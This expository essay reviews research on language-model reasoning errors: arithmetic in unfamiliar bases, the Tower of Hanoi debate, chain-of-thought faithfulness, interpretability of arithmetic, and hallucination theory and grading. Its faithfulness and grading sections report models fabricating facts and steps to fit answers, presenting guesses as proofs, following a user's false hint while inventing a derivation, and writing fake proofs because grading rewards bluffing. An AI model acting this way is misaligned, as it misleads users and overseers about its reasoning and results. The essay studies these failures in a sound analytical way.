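The control makes it unlikely that GPT-4 missed the instruction. Familiarity mattered, because without examples GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarely used. The gap between base 10 and the other bases also widened with longer numbers. On four-digit sums, GPT-4 scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied at least partly on procedures that did not transfer to other bases.

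The worked examples are the strongest evidence against the idea that GPT-4 had no general method. Sixteen sums cannot cover the thousands of possible ones, yet adding them to the prompt more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy in base 9. Either GPT-4 already had a usable method for carrying or it learned one from the prompt, and a lookup table could do neither. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar case from linguistics. In an earlier comparison, people followed deeply nested sentences better than models did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

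However, it is not always clear which demands are extra. Webb and colleagues found that models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet and found that the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did poorly. One could make the same objection to testing addition in base 9, where the carrying rule is different and the answers sometimes have more digits. But someone who understands addition ought to be able to carry at nine, so this demand seems to be part of the ability rather than an extra one.

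The degree view fits these results best. GPT-4 had a partial, unreliable grasp of addition that worked better in familiar bases. No one appears to have published the same test for a model from 2026, so these figures cover only models that are several generations old.

### Long puzzles and The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that reasoning models "collapse" on puzzles beyond a certain size. Mirzadeh had also led the GSM-Symbolic study. The following month, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Quanta Magazine was still trying to make sense of the contrast.

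The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, must be moved from one peg to another using a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. The standard recursive method is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, and then move the others on top of it. With n disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255.

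Models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. On the easiest puzzles, models without long reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model failed completely on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, but reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

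#### Output limits and accumulated slips

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objects that the models might have run out of tokens. A move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000 limit. This cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests instead that the models chose to cut their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

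In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made mistakes long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list. To test whether output length was the cause, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still had difficulty at around eight disks. Output length therefore explains some failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse.

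Occasional slips are a better explanation. A model that got each move right 99.3% of the time, independently of the others, would solve the puzzle about 80% of the time with five disks, 41% with seven, 17% with eight and 3% with nine. A graph of these figures would look like a collapse, although the model is equally good at every move. First errors would also tend to come early in a long solution, as they did.

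Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that random sampling caused the slips, because DeepSeek-R1 did no better at temperature zero. With eight disks, it solved no puzzles at temperature zero and 18.2% with sampling. This rules out random draws as the main cause, but a model that always takes its top-scoring token can still make slips. But a constant error rate does not explain why Claude's first error came after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12.

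#### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked the models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. He ran only a few trials, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. He takes this to show that the models understood the method and that the original test measured their ability to write out every move.

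Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. They compare the request to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

Making all 255 moves of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error mostly tests reliability, and plenty of people who understand the puzzle would lose their place. But writing a program for such a famous puzzle is also weak evidence of understanding, much like giving a correct definition of convergence. A fairer test would be to ask for a program that solves the puzzle from any legal starting position, including those with the disks spread over the three pegs. The usual program fails on these positions, although the recursive idea behind it still works.

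#### River crossings that nobody can solve

In another of Apple's puzzles, several actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that with six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve these versions.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases but maintain that the main finding stands, because performance mostly collapsed from three pairs onwards, and the puzzle with three pairs takes only 11 crossings to solve. Claude had managed 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but made an error here after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of this puzzle with more pairs are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few in training. If so, Claude's success with the Tower of Hanoi depended partly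 on familiarity, which supports the view that it lacked a general method for solving such puzzles.

It doesn't follow that reasoning models as a class lack one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, ten times each. It had little trouble with the versions that had a boat for two, including the three-pair case. It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which has a very long solution that is easy to find: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the pattern repeats until everyone is over, after 197 crossings. Four or five pairs with a boat for three have far shorter solutions, but Gemini found them much harder because few sequences of crossings work and no simple pattern repeats. Its weakness was in searching for a solution without such a pattern, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how much understanding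 a puzzle requires.

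## Written reasoning and computation inside the model

Most current models write out their reasoning. Reading it is a direct way to find the cause of a mistake only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the answer. Training rewards text for being likely or for earning a good score, and neither guarantees faithfulness.

### Yes to two opposite questions

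A model that answers yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" contradicts itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 4,834 such pairs of questions, asking each question ten times and requesting step-by-step reasoning. The questions compared dates, lengths, areas and positions on a map, so they required factual knowledge as well as logic.

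In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, typically because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. Many of these replies argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but the two contradict each other.

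Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to tend to answer either yes or no on questions of that kind, and the error had to go in the same direction.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
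| Llama 3.1 70B (no later training) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

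Run-to-run variation is not the main cause of unfaithful pairs. GPT-4o mini's rate of unfaithful pairs stayed close to 13% at three different temperatures. For the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria for unfaithfulness after many more runs.

Ambiguity is a more serious problem for the lowest rates. A manual check suggested that about 2% of the pairs were ambiguous, which is more than the total rate of nine of the 16 models, though it can't explain a rate of 13%. One of Claude's contradictions concerned the area of the city of Mérida, which different sources give as 27 or 59 square kilometres.

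Some contradictions began when the model didn't know a fact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, answered yes in 25 of 25 runs when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and yes in 23 of 25 runs to the reverse question. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after it to fit its answer. Without extended reasoning, Claude said it had no specific information when asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*; with extended reasoning, it gave dates from 1987 to 2013. The order of the names in the comparison question influenced which date it invented.

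Missing facts do not account for all the cases. Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the argument changed but the facts did not in a median of 18% of those pairs, as in the river example. These pairs look more like framing sensitivity.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for the leaning inside Llama 3.3 70B before it had written any reasoning. They used a probe, a simple program trained to read specific information from a model's internal numbers. Their best probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often the model answered yes to different kinds of question. The leaning therefore seems to come before the argument, although this correlation does not prove that one causes the other.

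### Shortcuts in correct solutions

Written reasoning can also fail to support a correct answer. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition, and examined only the solutions that reached the correct answer. They looked for clearly illogical steps that helped the model reach its answer and that it never acknowledged.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one example with n = 2, saw that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger n. A short, valid proof shows that a, b and c must all be divisible by 3 when n = 2, and must all be even when n is larger. Dividing them by 3 or 2 would then give ever smaller solutions in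 positive whole numbers, which is impossible.

Another of Claude's solutions replaced the divergent series 2 + 4 + 8 + … with −2 and still reached the right answer, 17/21. Analytic continuation can justify the step in this problem, but Claude simply applied the formula for convergent series.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Problems solved | Solved with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 69 | 13 (18.8%) |
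| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 114 | 5 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 81 | 3 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 172 | 2 (1.2%) |
| Qwen 72B | No | 41 | 10 (24.4%) |
| QwQ 32B Preview | Yes | 115 | 1 (0.9%) |

The paper gives 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ, but these figures seem to come from swapping the two models' numbers of solved problems. Either way, the models with extended reasoning took fewer shortcuts.

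Missing understanding does not explain most of Claude's shortcuts. In new conversations, Claude without extended reasoning judged 17 of its own 21 shortcut steps to be clearly illogical, but only 88 of its other 1,240 steps. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's ability to recognise shortcuts, because the researchers had used the same model with extended reasoning to find them. Still, a model that can recognise a bad step when asked to check it evidently has some of the relevant knowledge.

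When the models solved the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions also contained shortcuts. A plausible reason is that the models could guess the answers to these problems but not prove them, and training that checks only final answers does not discourage presenting a guess as a proof.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether the written steps influence the answer at all by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for an answer. If adding more steps no longer changes the answer, the model had probably reached it before writing them.

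Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, altered the steps instead. They gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school word problem and asked them to finish it, using 100 problems for each kind of alteration. A false calculation reduced accuracy the most, from an average of 96.4% to 78.4%.

| Model | Accuracy with a correct beginning | Accuracy with a false calculation |
|---|---|---|
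| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half of the total away. The altered beginning contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the altered beginning contained the error 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33, while Mistral Large used 33 without identifying the error.

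GPT-4o mini can surely add 42 and 14, so it probably failed because it used the supplied text without checking it, which is closer to framing sensitivity than to missing understanding. Its answer of 27 also shows that the written steps affected the result. But the researchers wrote those steps, and a model told to complete someone else's solution may reasonably treat the beginning as correct. It might be better or worse at detecting its own mistakes.

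The other alterations had smaller effects. Converting a quantity to different units lowered scores by 8.6 points on average, but many of the questions did not specify a unit, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. Removing steps lowered scores by 2.2 points, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered them by 0.4.

Attributing a false sum to the problem's author lowered the score by 2.8 points, and the effect could be indirect. In one case, the text correctly increased the number of daily squats from 35 to 40 to 45, then added that the author thought 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself kept growing, and answered 60 without adopting the false sum.

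### Changes of mind

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" and try another approach, which looks like someone noticing a mistake. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million pieces of written reasoning, mostly from small models at different stages of training. GPT-4o identified changes of strategy in about 6.3% of them.

When models changed strategy, their answers were usually wrong. On a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 14% of the time when it changed strategy and 33% when it did not. Much of this gap arises because models change strategy more often on hard problems. After adjusting for the problem, the gap was about 8 percentage points. The remaining gap is not evidence that changing strategy caused the errors, because a model has more reason to reconsider when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

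The researchers then prompted the same small model to reconsider every answer, and its accuracy on the competition problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The counts imply that about 23% of wrong answers became right and about 23% of right answers became wrong, so accuracy rose because most of the first answers were wrong. As with the repeated challenges described earlier, changes at these rates would lower the accuracy of a model whose first answers were mostly right.

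The "illusion" in the paper's title may not apply to stronger models. Changes of strategy were also rare in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o and did not clearly help, but in Vatter's experiment GPT-5 Thinking often abandoned a faulty proof and found a valid one. The paper's detection method also relied on phrases such as "wait", so it would miss a change of approach not marked by such a phrase.

### Looking inside a model

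Researchers can examine a model's internal numbers, called activations, instead of relying on its written account. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through usually a few dozen layers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and simple calculating units called neurons transform the result. The final list determines the scores for possible next tokens.

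The logit lens applies this last scoring step to the numbers from an earlier layer, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. For "226 − 68 =", it might reveal no number at all after ten layers, several numbers near 160 after twenty, and 158 after thirty. (This example is invented.)

Activation patching tests which parts of the model contribute to a calculation. A researcher runs the model on "226 − 68 =" and on "21 + 17 =", then repeats the first run with one part's output replaced by its output from the second run. If 158 becomes less probable or 38 becomes more probable, that part contributes to the calculation.

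In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) applied both methods to three small open models. They used 677 school word problems, each paired with an edited version that changed either the names or the number format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". A flip meant the model solved the original but failed the edited version.

| Model | All flips | New names | New number format | Flips repaired by patching |
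|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

These rates overstate the effect of wording because each model answered each version only once, at temperature zero, where any small change can redirect a long derivation. As with the single trials discussed at the start, up to 25% of pairs could flip even if the edit made the problem no harder. Chance could therefore explain most of the flips after a change of names, but not the flips after a change of number format.

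The 63.1% figure is also suspicious because it implies that Mistral solved at least that share of the original problems. Aravindan and Kejriwal cite an experiment in which Mistral-7B solved only 43.7% of problems from the same collection. The two experiments may have used different versions of the model, but the scoring is worth checking. The larger rewording studies also found much smaller effects from clear paraphrases.

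Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the original and edited prompts led to different top tokens. On average, this layer came earlier for pairs that flipped than for the rest: 9.1 versus 11.6 in Mistral, 13.0 versus 14.7 in Llama, and 17.2 versus 19.5 in Qwen.

They also measured how persistently the difference between the two runs grew from layer to layer. In Mistral, a randomly chosen flipped pair scores higher on this measure than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 67.9% of the time (an AUC of 0.679), compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 59.3% for Llama and 56.0% for Qwen. The measure is too weak to predict reliably whether a particular edit will cause a failure.

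The patching results suggest that Llama's failures often pass through a few identifiable places in the model, while those of the other two models are more spread out. Llama's 43 repairs left most of the model unchanged, which would be good evidence of framing sensitivity if the patches repaired the reasoning. But each patch came from a run that had already succeeded, and in the later layers it may have carried over the finished answer instead. More general repairs, which did not copy each problem's own successful run, fixed at most 12.2% of Llama's flips.

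### How models add and subtract

The computation inside a model is easier to see in simple arithmetic, because a single token can contain the whole answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. Attention copied the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and neurons in the second half of the model's layers then produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

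Each important neuron responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one of the inputs, such as being even. Many patterns together can determine the answer, although no single one does. For instance, only 158, 168 and 178 lie between 150 and 180 and end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The researchers call this combination of simple patterns a "bag of heuristics".

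They tested the account by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, though there were no fewer of them.

This mechanism uses rules that cover many new problems but do not guarantee the right answer, which supports the view that understanding comes in degrees. It differs from both a memorised table and the method taught in schools. A model that relied only on such rules would lack a general procedure for subtraction, so its errors would partly reflect missing understanding.

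However, the experiment did not let the models write out their working. A model that subtracts column by column in writing needs internal rules only for single digits, so it can follow a general procedure that its neurons do not perform in one step. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and that models that split numbers into digits might work differently.

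*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude. When Claude adds two numbers, one pathway estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a final 5 would give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying, which is a correct way to add but not the one it used. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from textbooks and to do it through training on many examples.

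Anthropic also gave Claude a hard problem and a wrong hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led to it. Suppose the last step is to multiply a difficult quantity by 5, and the user suggests that the answer is 4. The model divides 4 by 5 and writes that the quantity is 0.8, as though it had calculated the quantity directly. Missing ability and framing sensitivity both contribute to such a failure, because the model cannot do the calculation and the user's hint determines what it makes up. Anthropic presents the case as a proof of concept, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

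### Planning before the first step

A model may also do useful computation that never appears in its written reasoning. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on artificial word problems, so they controlled everything it had seen. Each problem defined many quantities in terms of one another, in random order, and the model had to find one of them. The researchers kept the arithmetic easy by having the model calculate only remainders after division by 23.

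The model solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on. It also solved most problems that required up to 32 operations, although its training problems required at most 21. Since the training and test problems shared no solution patterns, it must have learned a fairly general method.

The model's solutions also left out nearly all irrelevant calculations. If a problem defines X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y, the shortest solution calculates X and Y but not E. To leave out E, the model would have to identify the necessary quantities before it began writing. Ye and colleagues confirmed this with probes that could identify those quantities from the model's activations before it had written its first step.

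The probes also showed where some mistakes originated. On a harder set of problems, the model occasionally calculated a quantity it did not need. In roughly four out of five of these cases, the probe had classified the quantity as necessary from the model's activations before the model began its solution. Sampling during the solution could not have caused those errors, and the written steps did not show their origin.

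Ye and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply directly to models such as GPT-4, although they saw GPT-4 and GPT-4o calculate unnecessary quantities too. They trained their model on an almost unlimited supply of clean problems of one kind, which no general-purpose model gets for most of mathematics. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce a general method, but weak evidence about whether a particular large model has learned one.

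## What theory says about why models make things up

Ye and colleagues trained a small model on next-token prediction and it learned a general method, but large models trained in much the same way still invent steps and results. One theory attributes this to the statistics of training and the way graders score answers, another to the limits of computation, and a third to how common a task and its answer are in ordinary text.

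### Writing valid text and recognising it

A model that writes only true statements must in some sense be able to tell them from false ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about base models, which have completed only the first phase of training. The paper divides all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. The generation error rate, err, is the probability that the model writes something from E.

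The same model can also serve as a judge. It faces a mixture in which half the responses come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The judge accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If m is the share of the mixture that the judge misclassifies, then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong responses than valid ones. When the model answers questions, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model writes responses above the judge's threshold and how often those responses occur in the training text.

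For example, a question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is about 0.5%. If the judge misclassifies 20% of the mixture and δ is 1%, the model must give a wrong date at least 38% of the time.

The factor of 2 arises for both kinds of mistake a judge can make. Each error it wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the judge wrongly rejects valid responses that make up 10% of the mixture, those responses make up 20% of the training text, so a calibrated model must also write responses from below the threshold about 20% of the time. Valid responses can account for very little of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must be errors.

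Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after the first phase of training. If the model gave too little probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up would improve its predictions, and training should make that change. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this phase. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, so the bound is weaker for the models people use.

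The judge's error rate depends on the subject. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the share that never appear.

Counting letters follows a rule, but a model may not have learned to apply it. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Most calculations also follow rules, but the name of the person who proved a lemma, like a birthday, can't be worked out from a rule. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect a model that has learned to multiply to invent citations than to get products wrong.

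Hallucination is avoidable despite the bound. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could combine a calculator with a database of known answers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but would be badly calibrated as a model of text. This helps to reconcile two seemingly conflicting statements. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026), co-author Santosh Vempala calls hallucinations inevitable because models are calibrated to a limited dataset. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same work, says they are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

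### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, including two sets of mathematics problems, mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better even when the chance is only 1%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on the school problems in GSM8K has the same flaw, because any response without the right number earns zero.

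This could explain why GPT-5 wrote fake proofs of statements when it could not even prove the true versions. If a grader accepts one fake proof in twenty, bluffing scores 0.05 points on average and honesty scores zero. A grader that always recognises fake proofs removes the reward for bluffing, but it still does not reward honesty more than bluffing.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each prompt should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability c of being right can then expect

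c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). A guess made with 40% confidence is therefore worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, and the model should abstain.

| Confidence in the answer | Ordinary grading | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
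|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

The calculation describes an ideal test-taker that knows how likely it is to be right and wants the highest score. Experiments have begun to test whether real models behave this way.

### Stating a penalty and training with one

A version of this work appeared in Nature in 2026, with the proposal renamed "open rubrics". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the Nature version's scoring rule as 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which leads to the same decisions. Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four frontier models. Moon reports that the models abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

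Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. At t = 0.75, they abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, however, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same.

The models may not have known how likely they were to be right, so Moon also ran a test in which the prompt stated the probability that a proposed answer was correct. The model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly), the average score was 0.037. The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the models' decisions, while the threshold, which should have determined them, had almost none. This is a form of framing sensitivity. These models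 had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

Larger models have also ignored stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 frontier models school mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the 100-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only with more than 99% confidence. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. A model that answered every question and got 90% right would lose an average of 9.1 points per question at the 100-point penalty.

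Penalties were much more effective when Mohamadi and colleagues built them into training. They trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on competition problems, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

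A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by only about one percentage point. The model could evidently learn to recognise many of its doubtful answers, so lack of ability does not explain why it had never declined to give them. The penalty of 10 lost many more right answers, because the model also declined many problems it would have solved. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, with moderate rewards for "I don't know" reducing errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

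Kalai and colleagues suggest that a single model could be the best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. But when Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to respond to whatever penalty the prompt stated, it responded only weakly and did not match the models trained for a single penalty.

Tests can also reward honesty without asking models to estimate probabilities, as MathArena's test of false statements does.

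### Does every model have to hallucinate?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a result that sounds more sweeping. They treat a language model as a program that returns an output for every input, and assume that a function f gives the single correct output for each. By their definition, a model hallucinates if its output differs from f's on even one input.

Their proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, which a program could generate, and a list of all possible inputs s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The table shows invented outputs for the first few models and inputs.

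| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| h₁ | 4 | **9** | 6 |
| h₂ | 3 | 7 | **1** |
| f | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Each value of f is one more than the number on the diagonal above it, so f disagrees with h₀ on s₀, with h₁ on s₁, and so on. A program can compute f(sᵢ) by running hᵢ on sᵢ and adding 1. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input of a computable function. If f(sᵢ) is instead chosen to differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ, each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

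The theorem gives no error rate, partly because f depends on the models. It also does not show that any model must fail at a particular task that people care about. A pocket calculator, for example, is also a computable system, so it gets some function wrong, but that function need not be multiplication.

The theorem of Xu and colleagues also does not account for how often users ask the questions that a model gets wrong. Suppose that users ask s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and all the others incorrectly makes infinitely many errors, but a user will encounter one less than once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves more generally that, with a suitable algorithm and enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination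 can be made as small as one likes, even though the theorem still holds. If a model often hallucinates in practice, the cause must therefore lie in its data or its algorithm. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) agrees, but still regards hallucination as inevitable because a model that generalises beyond its data in an open-ended world cannot be guaranteed to be right.

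The conclusion depends on whether abstaining counts as hallucinating. Xu and colleagues allow one correct output per input, so "I don't know" is a hallucination unless f gives that answer. If a hallucination has to be a confident claim, a model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) argues instead that silence or refusal is a failure to complete the task. That is true, but failing to answer is different from making something up, and the difference matters to anyone who relies on the answer.

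A model that never answers is useless, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. But a system can run a given program for a million steps, then answer "yes" if it has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't. This system is never wrong, and allowing more steps lets it answer more questions. The paper shows, however, that there are two sets of questions, one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no, that no program can completely separate. Any system that always replies and is never wrong must therefore reply "I don't know" to some of them.

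### Embers of autoregression

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 12 is no harder than undoing a shift of 13, but people often use 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, so it is over 100 times more common in Internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that this difference in frequency would affect language models. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it, and the "embers" are traces of that training in tasks that have nothing to do with probability.

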